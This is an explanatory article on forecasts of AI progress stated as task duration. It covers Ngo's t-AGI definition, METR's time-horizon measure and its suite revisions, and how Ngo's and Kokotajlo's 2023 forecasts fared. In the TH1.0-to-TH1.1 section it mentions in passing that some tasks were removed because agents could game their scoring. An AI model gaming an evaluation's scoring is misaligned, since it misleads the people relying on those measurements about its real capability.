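# Forecasts of AI progress stated in task duration, and how they resolved

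## What a task-duration forecast claims

A task-duration forecast predicts the date by which an artificial intelligence (AI) system will manage work that takes a person a certain length of time. Examples would be "one-hour AI by 2025" and "one-month AI by 2030". Forecasters started using this form in 2023. Before then, they usually asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, meaning, roughly, a machine that matches people across most intellectual work. Years can pass without any event that would settle that question. Task durations provide intermediate milestones, so a forecaster can turn out wrong within a year or two.

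Nearly all of these forecasts use one of two definitions. The first is a standard of general ability that doesn't specify a test. The second is a statistic that an evaluation group computes from test runs, mostly on software tasks. People often cite the statistic as if it settled a claim about general ability, which causes much of the disagreement over who forecast well.

### t-AGI

The standard of general ability comes from Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). Ngo, then at OpenAI, calls a system a t-AGI if it outperforms most human experts at most kinds of cognitive work when each expert gets time t per task. A one-second AGI has to answer trivia questions, recognize objects in images and tell whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-minute AGI also has to look up facts, answer questions about a short passage and blur part of an image in Photoshop. A one-hour AGI has to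 take exams, write short articles, run online errands and do much white-collar work, such as diagnosing a patient or giving a legal opinion. A one-day AGI has to negotiate business deals, develop new apps and review scientific papers. A one-month AGI has to found startups, write software as large as an operating system and make new scientific discoveries.

Ngo compares the machine with experts because most people have hardly any practice at most tasks, so beating "most humans" at chess or programming means little. The time limit applies only to the humans. Ngo ignores how long the machine runs and how many copies run at once, because he thinks a system that can do a task at all will nearly always do it at low cost.

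Ngo's reasons for expecting longer tasks to be harder for machines are mostly about training. The longer a language model works on something, the further it strays from the situations in its training, and practice on long tasks takes more computing power and calendar time per example. Staying coherent over long stretches is also hard for people. One commenter on the post doubted that length was the right measure of difficulty, arguing that machines might soon summarize a 10,000-page book, which is a month's work, while a month of original research on a new kind of laser sensor would stay out of reach without new algorithms. Ngo granted that machines would not master all month-long tasks at once, and held only that they would master them closer together in time than one would otherwise expect. If that takes many years, "one-month AI" has no single date, and a forecast of it is meaningful only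 if it refers to most month-long tasks.

### The time horizon

Two years later, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a Berkeley non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, published a related measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A footnote describes the measure as similar to t-AGI. The accompanying paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), gives the full method.

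"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" uses 170 tasks that a computer can score automatically. The shortest take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster. Skilled professionals, with around five years' experience on average, were timed on most of the tasks. For these, the task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For the 21 tasks without a usable time, the length is the researchers' estimate.

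AI agents, meaning language models with software that lets them use tools, then tried each task about eight times. For each agent Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fit finds two numbers for each agent: β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve stands at 0.8. In the 2025 data it was four to six times shorter.

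The doubling time is the calendar time in which the best available horizon doubles. It is calculated from the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of each agent's horizon against its release date. Kwa and colleagues got 207 days, or about seven months, for 2019 to early 2025. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the horizons themselves are computed without the release dates, so the exponential trend is an observation rather than an assumption of the method.

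The hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and they measure how difficult the task is. The most common misreading is that the machine can work unattended for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so stringing short jobs together does not produce a long horizon. "Even odds" of success is an average across tasks, and the odds on a particular task can be very different. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent with a horizon of a little over two hours always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

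### Why one does not stand in for the other

A one-hour AGI must outperform most experts at most kinds of cognitive work when those experts get an hour per task. A system has a one-hour 50% horizon if it reaches a passing score about half the time on one-hour tasks from a single collection, nearly all of which are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The second standard is far lower, so systems should meet it well before the first. Kwa and colleagues state that their forecast is for a one-month horizon on software tasks and "not 1-month AGI".

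In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) reported horizons for mathematics close to those for software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use that depends on reading the screen. Ngo's Photoshop example, a one-minute task, is this kind of computer use. A model could therefore have a software horizon of an hour and still be unreliable at part of what Ngo requires of a one-minute AGI.

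### From a rate to a date

If the doubling time is D months, growth from a horizon of H₀ to one of H₁ takes

D × log₂(H₁/H₀) months.

Some forecasters give the doubling time, others a yearly multiple or the time for a tenfold rise, and each of these can be converted into the others. A tenfold rise is log₂ 10, or 3.32, doublings, so a forecaster who expects a tenfold rise every 18 months expects a doubling every 5.4 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year and the pace before 2024 at about threefold, which are doubling times of roughly 3.6 and 7 months.

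| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Tenfold rise | One hour to a working day (8 hours) | One hour to a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3x | 23 months | 21 months | 52 months |
| 4 months | 8x | 13 months | 12 months | 30 months |
| 3.6 months | 10x | 12 months | 11 months | 27 months |

Suppose the best model of January 2025 had a horizon of exactly one hour. Reaching a horizon of one working day, or eight hours, takes three doublings. A model with that horizon comes out in October 2026 if each doubling takes seven months, and in January 2026 if each takes four. A small difference in doubling time shifts later milestones more than earlier ones. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 for 2024 and 135 for 2025. Going from 210 to 135 days brings the one-day horizon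 forward by about seven months, and a horizon of one working month, which takes just over seven doublings, by about a year and a half.

All of this assumes steady exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. Some forecasters expect superexponential growth, in which the doubling time itself shrinks. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, three doublings take 19 months instead of 21, and no one could tell the two curves apart from the data. But the shrinking intervals add up to only 70 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite. Steady growth over the same 70 months gives ten doublings and a horizon of about half a working year. An infinite horizon would mean that the length of a task was no longer an obstacle for the system.

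The formula treats every doubling of task duration as the same size of step, but Nguyen and Fithian found that this fails on METR's own data. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Forecasts that projected the pace of models in the minutes range were therefore based on an unusually easy stretch.

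### What a forecast has to fix

A forecast resolves when someone can judge it true, false or undecidable by a stated measure on a stated date. "One-day AI by the end of 2026" does not resolve as written because it leaves four things unspecified, and each can shift the answer by months or years.

The kind of task makes the most difference. If horizons in some field are 40 times shorter than in software and grow at the same seven-month pace, that field runs about three years behind. Familiarity with the work also matters. When METR had people fix issues in its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, so the same task may take one person an hour and another a day. METR's figures are closer to the contractors' hours. Even within software, the choice of task suite matters, and METR has changed its suite twice. The original, TH1.0, dates from March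 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) released TH1.1, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the estimates for existing models shifted somewhat. TH2 followed in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that TH2 added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

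The date a forecast gives also depends on the success rate it requires. An 80% horizon four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon trails it by two to two and a half doublings, or 14 to 18 months at seven months per doubling. Most people who hear "AI that can do a day's work" probably imagine a success rate above 50%, and METR warns that a 50% horizon of some number of hours does not mean one can hand over every shorter task. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, which the existing task suites are too small to measure.

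When the horizon reaches one "day" depends on how a day is defined. A working day is 8 hours and a calendar day is 24. In a quick calculation in the comments under the 2023 post, Ngo counted a day as 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 47 minutes. If the horizon again starts at one hour in January 2025 and doubles every seven months, it passes Ngo's day in November 2025, the working day in October 2026 and the calendar day in September 2027. The convention for a month is firmer, and Kwa and colleagues count it as 167 working hours, since people do not work around the clock.

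Finally, the date in a forecast may refer to a model's release or to its measurement. METR plots each model at the date its developer announced it, but the measurement comes later, after at least a week or two of work and often more. Some models are never measured. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and METR added its horizon on 4 February 2026. A forecast for "the end of 2025" that depended on that model would be true by release date but false by measurement date.

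*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how specific a forecast can be in a sentence or two. It names METR's software suite, a 50% success rate and the end of 2026, and it states duration in hours instead of days, with a median of 24, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. But METR later warned that the suite in use at the time could not measure reliably above 16 hours, so even a careful forecast can predict durations that its test can't reliably measure.

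Measurement uncertainty also affects forecast dates more than doubling times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human task times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people who set the times were systematically fast or slow. With a doubling time of seven months, that shift would move the date of crossing any threshold by more than eight months. Measurement error may therefore account for a forecast that misses its date by a few months, but not for one that gets the doubling time wrong by half.

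Few of the early forecasters specified all four terms, and several wrote before METR's measure existed. The fair approach is to score each forecast first by its own wording, using whatever tasks, standard of success and date its author named, and then by the measured software horizon, which provides a common measure for all the forecasts.

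## The measured time horizons that forecasts are scored against

METR has estimated time horizons for more than 30 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The table gives the estimates that matter most for scoring forecasts. Most of the earlier models have two rows because METR estimated their horizons on TH1.0 and again on TH1.1. The table also gives a 95% confidence interval for each 50% horizon, which METR calculates by repeatedly resampling tasks and runs from its data and recomputing the horizon each time.

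| Model | Release | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | TH1.0 | 5.4 min | 2.5 to 10.3 min | 1 min |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | TH1.1 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 37 s |
| o1 | December 2024 | TH1.0 | 41 min | – | 6 min |
| o1 | December 2024 | TH1.1 | 38 min | – | 6 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | TH1.0 | 56 min | 28 to 94 min | 15 min |
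| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | TH1.1 | 1h | 32 to 106 min | 10 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | TH1.0 | 1h 34m | 48 min to 2h 45m | 21 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | TH1.1 | 2h 1m | 1h 14m to 3h 21m | 24 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | TH1.0 | 2h 17m | 1h 8m to 4h 41m | 25 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | TH1.1 | 3h 34m | 1h 57m to 8h | 32 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | TH1.0 | 4h 49m | 1h 49m to 20h 25m | 27 min |
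| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | TH1.1 | 5h 20m | 2h 50m to 12h 9m | 42 min |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | December 2025 | TH1.1 | 6h 34m | – | 55 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, as first published | February 2026 | TH1.1 | 14h 30m | – | 1h 3m |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | February 2026 | TH1.1 | 11h 59m | 5.3 to 66h | 1h 10m |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | TH1.1 | at least 16h | 8.5 to 55h | 3h 6m |
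| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | TH1.1 | 11h 18m | – | – |

Small differences between published figures are not meaningful, and much larger ones can also be noise. When GPT-5 came out, the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gave METR's figure for o3 as 1 hour 32 minutes, while METR later listed it as 1 hour 34 minutes on the same suite. In METR's note on the limits of the method, one of the original paper's main authors reports having no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5. According to the same note, the error is usually about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for the newest models.

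The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has widened since the first paper, which found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. On TH1.1, the ratio is nearly seven for GPT-5 and about ten for Claude Opus 4.6. At a ratio of ten, the 80% horizon is more than three doublings behind the 50% horizon.

In May 2026, METR's record also had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and METR warns readers not to treat it as a complete list of the most capable models. If an unmeasured model crossed a milestone first, the true date is earlier than the recorded one.

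### When models crossed one minute, one hour and one working day

These are the release dates of the first measured models to reach each duration. In the middle column, a model qualifies only if its whole 95% interval lies above that duration.

| Milestone | 50% horizon reaches it | Whole 50% interval above it | 80% horizon reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | March 2023 (GPT-4) | March 2023 (GPT-4) | March 2023 on TH1.0 (GPT-4); June 2024 on TH1.1 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
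| One hour | February 2025 on TH1.1 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet); April 2025 on TH1.0 (o3) | April 2025 on TH1.1 (o3); August 2025 on TH1.0 (GPT-5) | February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| One working day (8 hours) | February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | No measured model; the longest is 3h 6m (Claude Mythos Preview) |

The length of task that models could complete with a 50% success rate rose from a minute to an hour in about two years, and from an hour to a working day in about one. The first increase is nearly six doublings and the second is three, so the average doubling took about four months in both periods.

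The date when a model first reached a one-hour time horizon depends on the task suite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, measured 56 minutes on TH1.0 and exactly 60 minutes on TH1.1. The TH1.1 result only appeared in January 2026, so anyone scoring a one-hour forecast during 2025 would have used April, when METR published o3's horizon on the day of its release. Ngo once counted a day as 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 47 minutes. GPT-5 was the first to reach that length on TH1.1, in August 2025. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first on TH1.0 three months later, exceeding it by six minutes.

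The working-day crossing in February 2026 depends on one model, Claude Opus 4.6. Three others released in February and March, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, had horizons between 5 hours 42 minutes and 6 hours 30 minutes. When METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 using only the tasks it keeps private, the horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes, which is under a working day. The crossing was clear by April, when even the lower end of the interval for Claude Mythos Preview was eight and a half hours.

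No measured model has reached an 80% time horizon of 8 hours, a full working day. Mythos Preview, at 3 hours 6 minutes, would need about 1.4 more doublings. If the horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, the rate TH1.1 gives for models since 2023, a model released around October 2026 would reach 8 hours. That date is an extrapolation and should not be used to settle a forecast.

### From TH1.0 to TH1.1

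In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. It removed or revised tasks mainly because their instructions were confusing, agents could game the scoring, or the scoring had errors. The new suite has 66 very short software tasks, 157 tasks from the HCAST collection, and 5 from RE-Bench, a set of long research-engineering problems in machine learning. METR also moved its test runs from its own software to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. This changed some models' scores, but METR attributes most of the change in the estimates to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs.

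METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1.0. The estimates fell for early models and rose for recent ones. GPT-4's fell by 35%, that of its November 2023 version fell by 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. Most of the new estimates lay within the old intervals, but these shifts made the trend steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024.

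The same models showed faster progress because METR had changed the mix of tasks, although the two suites mostly overlap. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The long-run doubling time was 196 days on both suites, but this is weak evidence of stability because METR did not rerun the pre-2023 models and joined their old horizons to the new ones. The pace of tenfold a year in *METR Time Horizons*, a doubling about every 110 days, falls between TH1.1's two recent figures and almost matches TH1.0's figure for models since 2024.

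The extra tasks of eight hours or more made measurements at the top of the scale more precise. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the horizon estimate on TH1.0 to 2.3 times on TH1.1. But people had completed only 5 of TH1.1's 31 tasks of that length under timed conditions, one fewer than on TH1.0, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of estimated lengths across the whole suite at 29%, so METR relies on estimates most heavily for the tasks that determine the newest models' horizons.

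### The March 2026 correction and the 16-hour ceiling

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14 and a half hours. On 3 March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimate to just under 12 hours. The fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, so every model's success rate appeared to decline more gently with task length than it really did. A gentler curve crosses the 50% line later for a strong model, so the penalty had raised the strongest models' 50% horizons the most. It had tended to lower weak models' 50% horizons and had generally lowered 80% horizons for all models. According to METR's analysis, the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The table's 50% horizons for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1.1 date from January, before the correction, so they are probably a little high.

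Two months later the suite reached its limit. On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and a notice that measurements above that length were unreliable. Only five tasks in the suite were that long, and none took more than 30 hours. The problem was predictable because the tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026).

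The ceiling exists because the horizon is defined as the point where the fitted curve crosses one half, and METR needs both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails to locate that point. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the suite has few that it usually fails, so the estimate depends on the curve's slope over shorter tasks. A handful of successes or failures can then move the estimate by many hours. Above 16 hours, METR can use TH1.1 to tell that a model is beyond the ceiling, but not how far.

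### TH2

METR released its replacement suite on 20 November 2026 with the update by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR kept the basic method and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The gains were clearest on work that a computer can check and weaker on the tasks METR had added that require judgment.

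That supports the conclusion that growth on checkable software work did not stop when TH1.1 ran out of long tasks, but it doesn't by itself give a doubling time. Newsroom America says the original plot showed a doubling every four months. The 2025 paper's figure was seven months, and four is close to the later TH1.1 estimate for models since 2023.

Hours on TH2 also don't necessarily mean the same as hours on the older suites. Newsroom America describes the lengths of the new long tasks as estimates, and estimated lengths were already the weak point of TH1.1. Nguyen and Fithian, writing a month before the update, saw no reason to assume that difficulty for AI systems keeps rising with human time beyond 30 hours as it does below that. If it levels off, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a modest improvement in a model could add days to its horizon. Almost every forecast stated in METR's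 hours also predates TH2 and was made with one of the older suites in mind. TH1.0 and TH1.1 are therefore the right suites for scoring those forecasts, as long as their tasks are hard enough to measure new models.

### How far the analysis moves the numbers

In a March 2026 analysis, METR tried several defensible alternatives to its own method, and ErnestScribbler tested another. The measured time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 changes most under these alternatives, because it was the closest to the upper limit of the task suite at the time.

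| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons | Effect on their 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a different curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by as much as 100% |
| Use private tasks only | Usually within 5 to 10%; Claude Opus 4.6 down 40% | Mostly down |
| Cap every task length at 8 hours | Down 10 to 15% | Little change |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | Down about 30%, with anything from 0 to 60% possible | Up about 20%, with anything from 0 to 50% possible |
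| Count failed human attempts | Up 28 to 47% | – |

The choice of curve also affects the measured horizons. METR fits a logistic curve, which implies that a strong model almost never fails a very short task. Real models sometimes do, and each such failure counts so heavily in the fit that it flattens the whole curve. The flatter curve reaches 80% at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one. To show this, METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. With these better results, the model's 50% horizon, the headline number, fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The choice of curve may therefore explain part of the widening gap between 50% and 80% horizons, and part of the delay before the 80% horizon reached an hour. If another curve doubled Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 42 minutes, that milestone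 would move from February 2026 back to November 2025.

The drop from twelve hours to seven on private tasks comes almost entirely from leaving out RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. Four of them account for the difference, with Claude Opus 4.5 succeeding between 0% and 50% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate because Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimization problems.

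Noise in the task lengths is harder to deal with. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimated lengths within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably there partly because someone overestimated their length, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR also leaves out failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. This lowers the estimated lengths and the horizons, since a task that someone gives up on after six hours probably takes longer than six hours. The two errors may partly cancel, but no one has shown that they do.

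Most of these variations stay inside METR's published intervals. METR still considers the choice of tasks the biggest source of uncertainty, and the intervals already cover it. The exceptions are older models. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes moved outside METR's 95% intervals. They also scored each AI system's ability directly from its results across all the tasks, without converting the score into human time. After rescaling, those scores were almost identical to METR's plotted horizons. The plot therefore seems to capture the order of the models and the gaps in ability between them well, even where its conversion into minutes is doubtful.

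### Whether the speed-up could be an error

The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the slope of the trend line, though an error that grows with task length would. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has pointed out that if METR systematically misjudged the length of its long tasks, it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler similarly argues that harder tasks would look too short if METR gave them to its more skilled people, and that only METR has the data to check.

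Such an error would need to be large. On TH1.1, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is 6.5 doublings in 32 months, or one every 4.9 months. If the true doubling time were seven months, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be only about 83 minutes, roughly a quarter of the estimate and half the lower bound of its interval. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 on TH1.1 is 107 to 161 days, entirely below the long-run figure of 196 days. Progress since 2023 was very probably faster than the long-run trend, but how much faster is less certain, because the TH1.0 interval of 129 to 211 days includes the long-run figure.

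### Calling a forecast right or wrong

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is 3.6 doublings, or nearly 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. Because the interval is so wide, Cotra, who works at METR, declined to take the 12-hour figure literally. If one forecaster had predicted 8 hours for February 2026 and another had predicted 40, nobody could have told from the measurement which was closer.

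Because of the ceiling, the measurements in spring 2026 could still show that a forecast had been too slow, but could hardly show that one had been too fast. A forecast that the best model of April 2026 would have a four-hour horizon was wrong, because the whole interval for Claude Mythos Preview is above eight hours. A forecast of 40 hours for the same month can be neither confirmed nor ruled out, because the interval extends to 55 hours. Such a record will tend to make cautious forecasters look worse than bold ones, regardless of who was more accurate. On TH1.1, a forecast of 24 hours or of a working month can't be resolved once the best models pass 16 hours.

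The revisions can also change whether a past forecast counts as correct. Suppose someone had predicted in early 2025 that the best horizon would reach two and a half hours by the end of August. GPT-5 measured 2 hours 17 minutes on TH1.0, so the forecast would have narrowly missed. Five months later, TH1.1 put GPT-5 at 3 hours 34 minutes, which would have made the forecast comfortably correct. TH1.0 is the fairer test for target dates in 2025, because the forecaster could only have meant the suite that existed when the forecast was made. But TH1.0 stops at November 2025, so forecasts for later dates have to be scored on TH1.1, even if they were written with TH1.0 in mind. GPT-5's horizon is more than 50% longer on TH1.1 than on TH1.0.

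## The 2023 forecasts by Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo

Ngo used the t-AGI framework to make dated forecasts of general AI ability in the spring of 2023, two years before METR published a time horizon. He gave some in his post, *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, and others in the comments. Daniel Kokotajlo, then also at OpenAI and later lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, replied there with his own forecast of general ability, in which he expected faster progress.

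### Why Ngo expected long tasks to come late

Ngo's reasons were that staying coherent over time is difficult, that long episodes are far from a model's training data, and that practice on long tasks takes a lot of computing power and calendar time. He saw people's own trouble with coherence as evidence of the difficulty, since evolution presumably selected strongly for coherence. Ngo also suspected that current architectures were bad at long tasks, but gave this little weight because he expected fixes.

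One commenter found support for this in tests that the UK's AI Safety Institute reported in May 2024. Two models completed 20 to 40% of tasks that take a person under an hour, and none of the tasks that take more than four hours. On the longer tasks, the models made good initial plans but tested their solutions too little or failed to correct early mistakes. Another commenter objected to the argument from evolution, reasoning that humans have had abstract thought for only about 50,000 years, so evolution had little time to make them good at sustained abstract work. Their trouble with it is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is for a machine. This objection doesn't apply to the arguments about training.

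None of these reasons implies a particular rate of progress. Ngo said the predictions with dates were mostly intuition, informed by the framework. He also warned about selection bias, since he had devised the framework two years earlier and wouldn't have published it if he had changed his mind.

### Three dates that disagree

In the post, Ngo judged that existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs, and "a couple of years off" from being one-hour AGIs. That puts one-hour AGI at about 2025.

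According to the post, Ngo also thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2025 neural networks would beat any human on any computer task a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes.

In the comments, Kokotajlo asked how long it would be until an AI agent could work coherently towards goals over several days. In what he called a very haphazard answer, Ngo started from one second in 2023, counted a day as 10,000 seconds, and guessed that the duration would grow tenfold every year and a half. His estimate was six to seven years, which meant 2029 or 2030.

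The tenfold rate gives very different dates depending on where it starts:

| Duration | Starting from one second in spring 2023 | Starting from one minute in spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | mid-2027 | autumn 2024 |
| One hour | summer 2028 | end of 2025 |
| Ngo's day (10,000 seconds) | spring 2029 | summer 2026 |

Ngo's post put systems close to one minute, but his comment started from one second. At his rate, an increase by that factor of 60 takes two years and eight months. Going from one minute to one hour is also a factor of 60, so the rate roughly agrees with "a couple of years" for one hour. Ngo was therefore fairly consistent about the speed of progress but not about where the models of 2023 stood. That inconsistency was easy to fall into because his framework did not include a test.

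The claims also differ in how many tasks they cover. A t-AGI has to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks. One reader asked what percentile of people a system must beat and on what share of the tests, and another replied that the definition seems to set both at 50%. The ten-minute claim covers any human and any task, so it is false if a person still does better on one task.

Ngo himself expected most of the list to come true in closer to two years, or by spring 2025. He chose the end of 2025, 2.75 years out, because other people would judge by different standards.

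### Kokotajlo's faster forecast

Kokotajlo expected tenfold rises in task duration to come slowly at first and then faster and faster. He wrote out the two forecasts side by side, in seconds. The Ngo column is Kokotajlo's reconstruction, and he put a question mark in its heading.

| Year | Ngo, according to Kokotajlo | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 second | 5 seconds |
| 2024 | 5 seconds | 15 seconds |
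| 2025 | 25 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 2026 | 100 seconds | 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) |
| 2027 | 500 seconds (8 minutes) | No limit (singularity) |
| 2028 | 2,500 seconds (42 minutes) | – |
| 2029 | 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) | – |
| 2030 | 50,000 seconds (14 hours) | – |
| 2031 | 250,000 seconds (69 hours) | – |
| 2032 | 1,000,000 seconds (278 hours) | – |

Ngo's column rises a millionfold in nine years, or tenfold every 18 months. Kokotajlo's triples in the first year, rises almost sevenfold in the second and twentyfold in the third, and then has no limit. Kokotajlo explained that an entry of 100 means there are systems that can do "pretty much all relevant intellectual tasks" of 100 seconds or less, not just some task of that length. "Pretty much all" is stricter than Ngo's "most".

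He had two reasons for expecting acceleration. The first was that skill at short tasks would generalize to long ones. Once systems were really good at all 2,000-second tasks, which take a person about half an hour, he expected that a bit more scaling and tuning would quickly enable them to do much longer tasks.

Kokotajlo disagreed with Ngo's argument about training, which was that if a model has to practise on tasks as long as those it will do, each increase in length takes more compute than the last. Kokotajlo thought developers could train mostly on short tasks and then fine-tune a little on long ones. He traced his disagreement with several other forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra, to the same point. By his account, they thought that training a transformative system with 2020 methods would take about 10^36 computing operations, because it would need a great deal of practice on long tasks.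 His own figure was about 10^29, ten million times lower. He made the same argument in November 2023 in a written debate with two other forecasters, moderated by the forum user habryka.

The second reason was that AI would speed up AI research. Systems that could do all 2,000-second tasks would automate large parts of it. Systems that could do 10,000-second tasks would then arrive in under a year and speed up the research further. A reader asked whether this depended on discoveries no one could yet imagine or on pushing existing methods harder, and Kokotajlo said it was a bit of both.

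Kokotajlo admitted that the two forecasts would be hard to tell apart in time to be useful, because they don't diverge strongly until it's "pretty much too late". He would therefore also watch how fast AI research was going, which doesn't require agreement on how to measure task duration.

### Both columns against METR's software tasks

The comments date from spring 2023, so it makes sense to compare them with the best measured model each spring. The horizons are TH1.1 values converted to seconds. The suite has no comparable figure for spring 2024.

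| Spring | Model | 50% horizon | Multiple of Ngo's column | Multiple of Kokotajlo's column | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 210 | 210 | 42 | 37 |
| 2025 | o3 | 7,260 | 290 | 73 | 1,440 |
| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 57,600 | at least 576 | at least 29 | 11,160 |

The forecasts in both columns were far too low, even at an 80% success rate. If "2025" means the end of the year, they were even further off, because GPT-5.2 reached 23,640 seconds that December.

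But much of this gap was there from the start. GPT-4 was already out when the two men made their forecasts, and its software horizon was 210 times Ngo's entry for 2023 and 42 times Kokotajlo's. Both men were describing a much more demanding standard than a 50% success rate on software tasks, so these ratios don't measure how wrong they were about GPT-4.

Both did well on growth, which is a fairer comparison. From spring 2023 to spring 2025, the measured horizon rose 35-fold on TH1.1 and 17-fold on TH1.0, while Ngo's forecasts imply a 25-fold rise and Kokotajlo's a 20-fold rise. Over three years, Ngo's imply a 100-fold rise and Kokotajlo's a 400-fold rise, and the measured rise was at least 270-fold. A 400-fold rise would have meant a horizon of about 23 hours in spring 2026, which is above the 16 hours that TH1.1 can measure reliably but well inside the interval for Claude Mythos Preview.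 Ngo therefore probably forecast too little growth in the third year, and Kokotajlo may have been about right.

Ngo's rate, a tenfold rise every 18 months, is a doubling every 165 days. METR found the same doubling time on TH1.0 for models released since 2023. The match is partly luck, because TH1.1 gives 131 days for the same period, and *METR Time Horizons* puts the more recent pace at tenfold a year. Ngo had said that more careful work might persuade him to double or halve his 18 months, and all of these figures are within that range.

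Ngo's dates were still years late for software because his forecast started from one second. In Kokotajlo's table, the forecast reaches 10,000 seconds in 2029 and 50,000 in 2030, but Claude Mythos Preview had passed both by April 2026. If Ngo had started from GPT-4's 210 seconds, the same rate would have reached 10,000 seconds in autumn 2025. GPT-5 reached that length on TH1.1 in August 2025.

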